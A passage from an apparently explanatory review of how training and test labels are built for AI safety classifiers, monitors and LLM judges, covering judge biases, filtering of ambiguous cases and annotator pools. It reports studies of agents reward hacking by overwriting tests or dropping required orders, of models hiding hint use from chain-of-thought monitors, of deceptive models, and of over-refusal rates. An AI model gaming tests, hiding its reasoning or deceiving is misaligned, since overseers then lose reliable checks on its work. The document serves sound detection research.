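The results for finding successes on editable tests are less certain because they rest on few problems. The test set has 333 successes on 20 problems, with 80% of them on three, and the training set has 294 successes on 52 problems. The attempts in the test set are spread over 155 problems, so the scores for finding attempts don't have this weakness. But these attempts are easy to detect. About 98% of them involve changing the test file, and a rule that flags any such change has a within-problem AUROC of 0.920. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much the wrong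 label can hurt than of how well these detectors would find subtler cheating.

### Other datasets that count only success

A success label is appropriate for estimating how many passing solutions are fake, but it causes problems when developers use it to find or discourage the behavior. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes training runs in which a monitor with perfect information removed every response that successfully cheated by overwriting the test function. Cheating still broke out in four of ten runs. The monitor had left in responses that overwrote the function but failed anyway, and responses that overwrote it but also solved the problem correctly. In one of those four runs, these two kinds made up most of the remaining responses, so training could still reward the correct ones and reinforce overwriting tests.

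A label that requires success can also make a failed attempt look like a refusal to cheat. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses 7,114 agent runs and counts a run as a hack only if the agent earned its reward through an exploit. In 1,212 runs, the agent was told to hack but received no reward. The paper describes these agents as having refused and failed, while the source dataset's documentation calls each of these runs a "no-reward attempt". If all of these agents tried to hack, the label misses a third of the hacking attempts in the data.

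Recording attempts and successes separately avoids this confusion. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a procedure for agents that process orders and are scored on the share they complete. The procedure replays each run in a simulator and records an attempt whenever the agent drops an unfinished required order from its list or marks an order complete without evidence. It then undoes the exploit and recalculates the score. For example, an agent that completes six of ten required orders and drops two of the others scores 6/8, or 75%. Restoring the two orders lowers the score to 60%, so the exploit succeeded. If the agent had completed no orders, its score would be zero either way, and the procedure would record an attempt without a success.

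### Discarding ambiguous or unreadable cases

Other filters remove cases altogether. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o rated each sample's stakes, and its confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. Samples with stakes of 1 to 3 were labeled "low-stakes" and those with 8 to 10 "high-stakes". The researchers discarded samples with scores in between or low-confidence ratings. They applied this kind of rule to both the training and test data, though the paper gives the confidence cutoff for the test data as 8 in one place and 6 in another.

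To see what such a rule does to the selection formula, suppose that a cutoff between 5 and 6 would separate low stakes from high, and that 100 messages about workplace injuries have these scores:

| GPT-4o's score | Messages | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 40 | 40 |
| 6–7 | 30 | 0 |
| 4–5 | 20 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 10 | 10 |

Before filtering, 70% of the messages are high-stakes. The filter keeps 40 of the 70 high-stakes messages and 10 of the 30 low-stakes ones, so it keeps high-stakes messages at about 1.7 times the rate of low-stakes ones, and their share rises to 80%. A classifier trained on the filtered data will be too confident about messages like these. The effect is worse if all the borderline cases of some kind belong to the same class, as the 100 harmful replies with refusal wording did.

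McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six test sets, which is impressive given that the training data were synthetic and most of the test data were not. But the filter had removed ambiguous cases from the test, so the score measures how well the probes separate clear ones. One proposed use is a two-stage system like Kramár and colleagues', where the samples with the least certain probe scores go to a larger model. In deployment, many of those samples would presumably be ambiguous cases of the kind the filter removed.

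People can disagree about a case even when the judge is confident. The researchers labeled 20 samples from each test set by hand. Pairs of them agreed on high or low stakes 78% of the time, and they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. On a collection of prompts that were meant to provoke harmful replies and often depended on cultural knowledge, the two figures were only 58% and 75%. The samples are small, but the filter seems to have removed cases that were hard for GPT-4o and left in many that are hard for people.

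Some filters use the judge's output rather than its certainty. Hollinsworth and colleagues dropped transcripts if judge models rejected the intended label or didn't return a readable verdict, so their low estimate of label errors applies only to transcripts that passed this filter.

Dropping unreadable verdicts would cause little bias if they occurred at random, but models sometimes refuse to assess harmful text. Language models often refused when McKenzie and colleagues asked them to classify test samples, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities of two prewritten answers instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues left some commercial models out of a comparison of monitors because those models blocked too many requests. If a judge returned a readable verdict for 95% of harmless transcripts and 70% of otherwise similar harmful ones, the filter would keep harmful transcripts at about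 0.74 times the rate of harmless ones, and the labels would understate how often that kind of transcript is harmful.

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and reports misbehavior, such as adopting a wrong answer because a hint in the prompt suggested it. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano wrote the training reports. The researchers kept a report only if it followed the required format and every quotation in it exactly matched the original text, which left 22,448 reports.

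The quotation rule sensibly guards against invented evidence, but it probably affects some verdicts more than others. A report that finds no misbehavior may contain no quotations, in which case it can't fail the test, while a correct accusation fails if one quoted word is misplaced. The rule also makes misbehavior easier to label when it leaves something to quote. A model that silently switches to the hinted answer may never mention the hint. Yang and colleagues found this kind of concealment common, especially when the prompt claimed that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

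They then selected 6,000 of the reports in which the monitor had reached the right verdict and used them for ordinary fine-tuning. For preference training, they made 7,352 pairs of reports, each with a right and a wrong verdict on the same reasoning. They reported a score that combines the rates of missed misbehavior and false alarms for 32 combinations of dataset and hint. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score in 28 combinations. Preference training raised it in 16, lowered it in 14 and left two unchanged. Contested cases may therefore be useful for training, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to establish this.

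### What borderline cases are worth

The argument for filtering out borderline cases is that their labels are often close to random. Training on them may teach a classifier the judge's quirks, and testing on them penalizes it for reasonable disagreement. A small dataset has few correct examples to outweigh the mislabeled ones.

With plenty of data, however, errors on borderline cases may be among the least harmful. Menon and colleagues' result on rankings applies when errors are most common in the cases whose true answer is least certain, and these are the cases the filters remove. Keeping them adds some noise, but removing them leaves the classifier with little data for learning where the boundary lies.

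There is little direct evidence that borderline cases improve a classifier. Sreedhar and colleagues had a guard model classify each sample in WildGuardMix's training set four times. It classified 85% of them correctly all four times. They defined difficult samples as those it got right two or three times, added extra copies of these to the data and trained again. Performance rose by only 0.5%, but the difficult samples were already in the training set, so the experiment doesn't measure how much removing them would hurt performance.

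*BARRED* (2026) generates synthetic training examples close to the boundary of a policy. In one example, which concerns users who repeat the same message, the user asks two nearly identical questions, whether adding more bets to a parlay would "increase" the payout and whether it would "decrease" it. One judge model argued that the user was just rephrasing the same question. Examples like this can teach a classifier where the policy's boundary lies, but only if the policy makes clear which label is correct.

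The argument for keeping borderline cases is stronger for test data, because removing them changes what a score means. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses an unpruned dataset of unprompted deception to measure how often the model deceives. It trains and tests probes on a second version of the dataset, which is balanced and excludes ties between types of deception. The filtering therefore doesn't affect the estimate of how common deception is, but the probes' test scores still come from the filtered version.

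Another option is to keep the ambiguous cases and mark them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) draws 300 agent transcripts from a benchmark in which each transcript has two human labels, one under a strict reading of the rules and one under a lenient reading. Half are clear cases, where the two labels agree, and half are ambiguous, where they differ. The researchers can report results for each half separately. They used the human labels instead of a model's ambiguity score so that the marking wouldn't depend on the judges they were testing.

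## Language models as labelers

Most examples that pass such filters get their labels from a judge model. GPT-4 labeled the replies in WildGuardMix, GPT-5 relabeled the lies studied by Hopkins and colleagues, and GPT-5.4 classified HACKTRACE runs by whether they contained shortcuts. A judge model can apply a single written definition to hundreds of thousands of examples, but it can repeat the same mistake across all of them.

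### How a judge produces a label

The developer first writes a definition of the behavior, often called a rubric. For the payroll email, the criterion might be whether the reply contains a ready-to-send message that tricks people into revealing passwords. With a vaguer criterion, such as whether the reply is harmful, the label would depend on whether the judge treats a security drill as a good enough reason to write the message.

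The choice of rubric can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested judges on 520 human-labeled pairs of requests and replies about financial misconduct. One rubric asked whether the reply carried out a harmful behavior, another whether it violated a policy, and a third whether it helped an attacker even indirectly. Llama Guard 3 8B was 75%, 60% and 84% accurate, respectively, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B stayed between 91% and 92%. Some variation is reasonable because the three questions differ in meaning but the human labels stayed the same.

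Next, the developer decides what the judge reads. It may get the whole conversation or only the last reply, along with side information such as an answer key or a log of changed files. More context isn't always better. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a model describe a request and one reply to it in a single call, for instance by saying whether the request asked for step-by-step instructions. In 291 of 481 pairs of replies to the same request, the model described the request differently depending on which reply came with it. They later had the model describe each request once, without any reply.

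The judge then writes its verdict, and a program extracts the label from the text. This step, called parsing, fails if the judge writes something other than a verdict. When Lyu and Rahmani asked Llama 3.3 70B to describe 200 requests in a fixed format, it returned a refusal or a message of support for eight of them. All eight were among the 22 self-harm requests marked as harmful. The model returned a readable description for all 19 self-harm requests that only resembled harmful ones.

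Dropping the unreadable outputs would keep 14 of the 22 harmful self-harm requests and all 19 others, so the ratio in the selection formula would be 0.64. Recording the unreadable outputs as "harmless" would be worse, because it would mislabel the most serious cases.

Some developers finish by combining the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote.

### Errors that a student classifier inherits

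A classifier trained on a judge's labels is often called a student. If the judge's mistakes correlate with a topic or style, the student learns them as part of the behavior.

Suppose that 1% of chemistry replies and 1% of cooking replies are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful replies on both topics, but it mislabels 10% of the harmless chemistry replies and only 1% of the harmless cooking ones. It will label 10.8% of the chemistry replies and 1.9% of the cooking replies as harmful. The student learns that chemistry replies are almost six times as likely to be harmful, so a chemistry reply will need less other evidence of harm to cross the student's threshold.

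The same thing happens with length if the judge is stricter about long replies, and with apologies or polite wording if the judge is more lenient toward replies that contain them.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured several of these biases in 11 judge models from five families. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts in five areas, including misinformation, self-harm and toxicity. Various models answered them, giving 2,303 pairs of replies, and three people compared the safety of the replies in each pair. The researchers then tested whether the judges' verdicts changed with five features that shouldn't affect safety: an apology at the start, a made-up source, a friendly offer of more help at the end, a longer wording with the same meaning, and the order of the two replies.

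In one test, the judge compared a reply with a copy of itself that had one of these features added. The correct answer is a tie, so the score is the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. The other test used real pairs of replies from two different models. The researchers added a feature to all of one model's replies and measured how much its win rate changed. The table gives results for seven of the judges, in percentage points:

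| Judge | Apology, same reply | Longer wording, same reply | Apology, real pairs | Order, real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −25 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −14 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −12 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | −5 | 1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | 8 | −8 | 0 |

A positive number means that the judge favored the added feature or, in the last column, the reply it saw first. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated a harmful reply as safer once it began with an apology. The two replies were otherwise nearly identical, so the 97-point result overstates the effect on ordinary data. The effect was much smaller on real pairs, probably because those replies also differed in content. Longer wording changed win rates by less than 2.5 points on real pairs for every judge. This suggests that length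 alone matters little, although longer replies in real data often contain more information too.

The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. A classifier trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels might learn that apologies are a sign of safety, while one trained on Command R's might learn the opposite.

Agreement with people was a poor guide to these biases. The judges agreed with the annotators' majority 62% to 71% of the time. Larger models generally agreed more but were not consistently less biased. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the human labels just by recognizing apologies. Some of the disagreement with people may come from the instructions, because the annotators had a more detailed definition of safety than the judges did.

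These results are limited evidence about training labels. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less biased. The judges in these studies also compared two replies, whereas labeling a detector's training data usually requires judging each reply on its own. An apology that decides a close comparison might not change the label on a plainly harmful reply.

### Answers that a judge labeled as refusals

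A judge, like phrase matching, can wrongly count a reply as a refusal because of how it begins. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. They identified refusals by matching phrases, then used a small judge, Gemma-3-4B, to catch hedged replies that contained none of the phrases.

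Three annotators checked 500 replies that the judge had labeled as refusals. At least two of them found a substantive answer in 136 of the replies (27.2%), and all three did in 130. In a typical case, the model wrote that it had no data on the question and then estimated the answer as 3. The annotators saw only replies labeled as refusals, so the check doesn't measure how many refusals the judge missed.

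The researchers also wrote a rule-based screen for such mistakes. It flagged 27.6% of the 500 replies but 36.5% of all 218,901 supposed refusals. A simple random sample of 500 would be unlikely to differ this much from the full set, so the judge's error rate across the full dataset may be higher than 27%.

The study's main results held after the correction. Before it, models refused sensitive questions an average of 7.3 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Relabeling the flagged replies as answers lowered this gap to 6.2 points. The researchers also found that when a model refused a sensitive question, the probabilities it gave the possible answers matched survey data better than the answers it gave freely. This effect was slightly stronger when they excluded the flagged replies.

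Results for individual models were less reliable. For the Arabic model FANAR-1.9B, the difference in refusal rates fell from 20.5 points to 1.9, and for Aya-Expanse-8B it fell from 27.3 to 11.6. Both models tend to write long, hedged replies. Errors concentrated in two of the 26 models can have little effect on the average, but a refusal detector trained on the same labels could learn to mistake those models' writing style for refusal.

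### Rule-based labels in preference training

Lyu and Rahmani tested what happens when fixed rules replace the judge's overall verdict. They studied preference training, which teaches a model to favor one of two replies, rather than detector training, but their work is useful here because they trained models on two sets of labels for the same examples.

In this method, Llama 3.3 70B only fills in a form, giving the topic of a request and answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request asks for a specific method and whether the reply is mainly a refusal. Eight written rules turn the form into a verdict. For example, a refusal is justified if the topic is sensitive and the request asks how to do something. A fixed ranking of the verdicts then determines which of the two replies is better. Anyone who disputes a label can look up the answer or rule that produced it.

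For comparison, the same Llama model also judged each reply directly. The two methods agreed on 350 of 443 pairs and preferred opposite replies in the other 93. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B on each set of labels, five times per set, and measured how often it refused:

| | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Trained on judge labels | 45.6% | 84.8% |
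| Trained on rule-based labels | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The refusal rate on harmless prompts was 5.1 points lower with the rule-based labels than with the judge's labels. The difference on toxic prompts was too small to distinguish from chance variation between training runs.

Lyu and Rahmani say this isn't a general comparison of rules and judges. The training pairs were selected for the rule-based method, and none were chosen using the judge. They also designed the comparison after seeing their main results and trained only one model. They don't treat either set of labels as correct, so the 93 reversals aren't a count of the judge's mistakes.

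The rules also depend on the answers in the form, which can be wrong. The model marked 43 of 182 requests as asking for step-by-step instructions when a majority of six people judged that they did not, and it never made the opposite mistake. Such errors would lead the rules to treat some general questions as requests for practical help. Recording each step makes these errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

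### Fourteen chances to be wrong

Many safety policies list several kinds of harm and count a reply as unsafe if it falls under any of them. Lim and colleagues give the example of BeaverTails, a dataset that applies this rule to 14 harm categories. Suppose a judge checks each category separately and has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each, independently of the others. The chance that a harmless reply passes all 14 checks is 0.98^14, or about 75%, so the judge will label about 25% of harmless replies unsafe.

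If 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful and the judge catches all of them, it will also flag about 2,440 harmless ones, so only 4% of the "unsafe" labels will be correct. To keep the judge's overall false-positive rate at 5%, its rate in each category would have to be about 0.37%.

Real false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A news report about a drug gang might trigger the categories for drugs, violence and crime at once. The overall false alarm rate would be 2% if the false alarms from all 14 categories fell on the same replies, and 28% if they never overlapped. Overlap lowers the overall rate but concentrates the errors on certain subjects, and a student model can learn to treat those subjects as signs of harm.

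### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

A majority vote can remove many errors if judges make them independently. With three judges that each mislabel 10% of replies, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. If the three always made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong on 10%, and the judges would agree perfectly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven families had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct. The effective number of votes is

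n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes, and if φ is 1, they count as one. The measured φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same φ, no number of additional judges would raise this above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right on about 94%. Hard items explain some of the errors the judges shared, but only 7% of the gap between the real and simulated majorities by Kohli's main estimate. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

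Shared training data are a plausible cause. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, and sometimes on the output of each other's models. If apologies usually accompany safe replies in that text, models from different companies can all learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Kohli didn't test this explanation, and Kohli's tasks didn't involve safety. But nine of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 judges favored the reply with the apology in the first test, so a vote among all 11 would probably have the same bias.

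Choosing judges with opposite biases may help more than adding judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, which had little bias, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which favored answers in opposite positions. This group was much less biased than most single judges and did better than a group of all the large models or all the small ones, but it was still sensitive to apologies and order. The researchers also chose its members using results from the same data, so it would probably do worse on new data.

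### Human and model labels in Aegis 2.0

In Aegis 2.0, a dataset by Ghosh and colleagues, people labeled whole dialogues, and three models then voted on whether each reply in the unsafe dialogues was itself unsafe. The dataset keeps every harm category that any of the three models named. But one model's false alarm in one category can't get a reply labeled unsafe, because that label depends on the vote.

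When Ghosh and colleagues gave each reply its dialogue's label instead of the jury's, their guard model's F1 for harmful replies fell from at least 0.75 to 0.51 on WildGuard's test set and from at least 0.79 to 0.52 on XSTest. The human labels may have been right for the dialogues, but they were poor proxies for reply labels.

To choose the jury, the team compared four models and eight prompts. The prompts described the harm categories in different ways and included either the whole conversation or only the reply. The team picked the combination whose labels best matched those of the WildGuard model on 2,000 examples. The final jury consisted of Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B. It left out Nemotron-4-340B, whose labels closely followed those of Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral-NeMo. Those two models both come from Mistral, so two related models can outvote the third.

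Using WildGuard as the reference could also have passed on its flaws, because a jury that shared its susceptibility to refusals would have matched it better. In Feng and colleagues' tests, however, inserted refusals had almost no effect on the guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or its derivative, so there is little sign that this happened.

The jury didn't label everything. Gemma wrote 5,200 replies to harmful requests, and these were all labeled safe because it had been instructed to refuse. Another 3,840 examples had a majority human label of "needs caution", and the team counted these as safe when it trained its models. A "safe" label in Aegis 2.0 can therefore come from a human vote, a jury verdict, an instruction to refuse or the decision to count "needs caution" as safe, and a student model is trained on the same label in all four cases.

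### Synthetic examples written from rules

Developers can also start with rules and generate examples to fit them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic to stop Claude from helping people make chemical and other weapons. Their "constitution" lists restricted kinds of content, such as how to buy restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

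A model without safety training writes requests that cover these categories, with harmful and harmless replies to each. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise enter the data as examples of harmful replies. The team then translates and rewords the examples, adds jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks. It also adds ordinary harmless text from contractors.

The label in such data comes largely from what the generating model was supposed to write, so it is a proxy label. A reply labeled harmful could be too vague to help anyone. The refusal filter could also discard replies that apologize before helping, the mistake that Zahraei and colleagues found. Rewording and translation weaken the link between style and label only if the developer applies them to harmful and harmless examples alike. If only the attacks were translated into French, the classifier could learn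 to treat French as a sign of harm.

The permitted list helps keep a classifier from learning the topic instead of the harm, because it supplies harmless examples on the same subjects. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes this further. Its developers fix the rules before generating any data, and the rules name legitimate contexts such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. The harmless examples resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. The data will still lack any kind of harm that the developers did not think to include in the rules.

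Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on people and traffic that had no part in generating the data. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on an early version, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of new jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. These results are good evidence that classifiers can learn something useful from synthetic data, though the strongest human test and the low refusal rate come from different versions.

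The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes probes trained on scores from another model, a larger classifier, instead of the synthetic data's yes-or-no labels. Such a score, called a soft label, might be 0.6 for a borderline reply and 0.99 for a blatant one. Soft labels can correct errors in the original labels, but the probe also inherits the larger classifier's mistakes. The probe needed only about a quarter of the data, and more examples didn't improve it.

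In the deployed design, a probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system. The abstract by Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

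### Cost, consistency and hidden evidence

Human labeling is slow. About 12 annotators spent six months making 86,736 annotations for Aegis 2.0, a dataset a fifth the size of HACKTRACE. A language model judge is faster and can relabel everything when the policy changes. METR's bill of roughly $400,000 for AI services suggests that the savings are smaller for long agent transcripts.

Judges are also fairly consistent. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their comparisons with settings meant to remove randomness, eight of the 11 judges changed at most 1.6% of their verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo changed the most, at 5.7%. Consistency makes a judge's errors easier to study, because they will usually recur when the test is repeated, but it also means that running the same judge several times will do little to correct them.

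A judge can also use evidence that the student won't have in deployment, such as the correct answer, an agent's secret instructions or the files the agent changed. GPT-5.4 could therefore label HACKTRACE runs from their final files and test results, while the probes learned to detect the same shortcuts from activations. This works only if the student's input contains some sign of the behavior. Otherwise the student can only learn things that happen to correlate with the label, such as task difficulty.

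Dividing the work into steps can make a judge more accurate. In a 2026 competition, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used a small Qwen model to detect lies by much larger models. The judge first answered the question without seeing the larger model's reply, then broke that reply into separate claims. It then classified the reply as honest or deceptive twice, with the options in opposite orders, to cancel any bias toward the first option.

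On the harder of the two datasets, this method had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.92 for three families of models. The competition's simpler judge scored 0.53 to 0.61, and its basic probes 0.46 to 0.71. EleutherAI's team had tuned its method on these datasets through repeated submissions, so the method might do worse on new ones. Most of the lies were false claims that a small model could check with its own knowledge. The team doubts that a weaker judge would be as useful when a stronger model distorts the results of difficult research or leaves out something important.

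## Human annotators and how their votes are combined

Developers usually check judge models against people, so human labels often remain the standard even for data that a model labeled. Human labels depend on whom the developer recruits, what annotators are told and shown, how many rate each item, and how their votes are combined into one label. Most research on these choices concerns toxic comments and hate speech, and several of the main studies predate today's chatbots.

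### Who rates the examples

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated the prejudiced posts, with a correlation of −0.57. More conservative people also rated those posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. Race mattered less, with Black raters giving the prejudiced posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale of offensiveness and white raters 3.59.

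The second part of the study was closer to ordinary labeling, with 173 raters and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts lower ratings, while conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. A mostly conservative pool could therefore label too few prejudiced posts as "toxic" and too many posts in African American English. Sap and colleagues asked for personal impressions and didn't define toxicity, so raters' beliefs could have a large effect on their ratings.

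*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which the researchers had picked for mentioning one of the two groups. On average, the pools' ratings differed little. The odds of a "toxic" rating were about 4% lower in the control pool than in the LGBTQ pool, and the control and African American pools didn't differ significantly.

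The averages were close partly because disagreements went in both directions. The control pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale on about 12% of comments, and from the LGBTQ pool's about as often. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment pointed out that a news story had left out that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and no control rater did. With five raters per pool, some of these gaps would arise by chance, and the study had no second control pool to show how many.

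Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the classifier trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best, with an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control pool and 0.709 for the African American pool. On ordinary news comments the order reversed, with 0.869 for the LGBTQ pool, 0.903 for the control pool and 0.914 for the African American pool.

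Screening is another form of selection. To join any pool, candidates had to score at least 75% on a 50-question test. Such a test can exclude people who sincerely reject its definition of toxicity as well as careless ones, so Goyal and colleagues left out ambiguous examples about the two groups.

A person's background is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular item. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 AI prompts, most of them borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Adding two or three members of a group to a pool of annotators therefore doesn't ensure that the labels reflect that group's range of views.

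### What annotators are told

Instructions can matter more than recruitment. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
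| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement of 74% with a kappa of 0.20 implies that people labeling at random, with the same overall share of hateful labels, would have agreed about 67% of the time. Detailed guidelines improved agreement compared with asking for personal feelings, but the short definition did not. High agreement shows only that people applied the same rule, which could be a bad one.

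Small changes to the question can also affect groups' ratings differently. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, annotators rated harm to themselves and harm to others separately. The gap between the two scores was larger for white annotators than for other annotators, so if a developer asked only one of these questions, the measured difference between groups would depend on which one it was.

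### Ratings by members and non-members

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, studied recruitment and context together. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Asian people, and had GPT-4o write one harmful and one harmless context for each post. Each context consisted of a comment before the post and a comment after it. Removing poor contexts left 6,822 items, 4,302 of them with context. Three members of the group in question and three non-members rated how toxic each item would be to that group, from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

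Annotators who belonged to the group a post was about reached different labels from non-members on 27.5% of items. Non-members more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw. Recruiting more members would therefore make the labels stricter for posts about some groups and more lenient for posts about others.

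Chance probably accounts for part of the 27.5%. If members and non-members held identical views and each person had a 20% chance of calling a given post toxic, two panels of three would still reach different majorities 19% of the time. But chance wouldn't explain why the disagreements leaned one way for some groups and the other way for others, and the overall difference in ratings was statistically significant.

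Context tended to change labels from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to harmless for posts about the other five groups. It brought members' and non-members' labels closer together on posts about Asian and Black people but moved them further apart on the rest.

Annotators and the classifier should get the same context. If annotators read a whole conversation and the classifier gets only the last message, identical messages can carry opposite labels because of context missing from the classifier's input. An annotator who saw the payroll email without the request wouldn't know that anyone had mentioned a security drill.

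Suvarna and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the labels and tested each model on 669 items, treating members' labels as correct. Accuracy was 64.3% before training, 72.3% after training on non-members' labels, 74.9% with everyone's votes combined and 75.2% with members' labels. The best model without this training, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 69.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on this kind of data, whichever version of the labels was used. Training on members' labels rather than combined votes gained only two more correct test items, and the test favored members' labels by design.

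### Three votes from a mixed pool

Suppose that people in group A call an item harmful with probability 0.9 and people in group B with probability 0.2. If 20% of the pool belongs to group A, the probability that a random rater calls the item harmful is

p = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

A majority of three needs at least two such votes, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 27%. If half the pool belongs to group A, p rises to 0.55:

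| Share of group A in the pool | One rater says "harmful" | Majority of 3 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 27% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% | 57% | 65% |

A classifier trained on many items like this one would learn a 27% probability of harm from the first pool and 57% from the second. With a threshold of 50%, it would pass such items after training on the first pool and flag them after training on the second, even though nobody's opinion had changed. A few annotators can make this difference. In a team of 12, like the one behind Aegis 2.0, replacing three people could raise group A's share from 25% to 50%.

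In this example, adding raters makes the label more predictable but also more dependent on the makeup of the pool, because the votes reflect opinions instead of errors. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) simulates the opposite case, where every item has a correct answer and raters usually find it, but less reliably for items about one group. In that simulation, majority voting exaggerated the difference between the groups only when there were fewer than 15 raters. In a second simulation, where raters were wrong more often than right, larger crowds didn't make majority voting reliable.

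A developer could use the share of "harmful" votes as a soft label instead of recording the majority. This avoids the extra distortion from majority voting, but the label would still be 0.34 with one pool and 0.55 with the other. Recording the votes by group preserves both probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, so the developer can calculate the expected share for any other mix of these raters.

### Carelessness, unclear definitions and different values

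*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Google Research, collected enough votes per conversation to examine why people disagree. 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" vote.

The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This changed the makeup of the pool, because they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. These numbers are small and the removed raters may well have been careless, but a quality check can undo some of the demographic balance that recruiters worked for.

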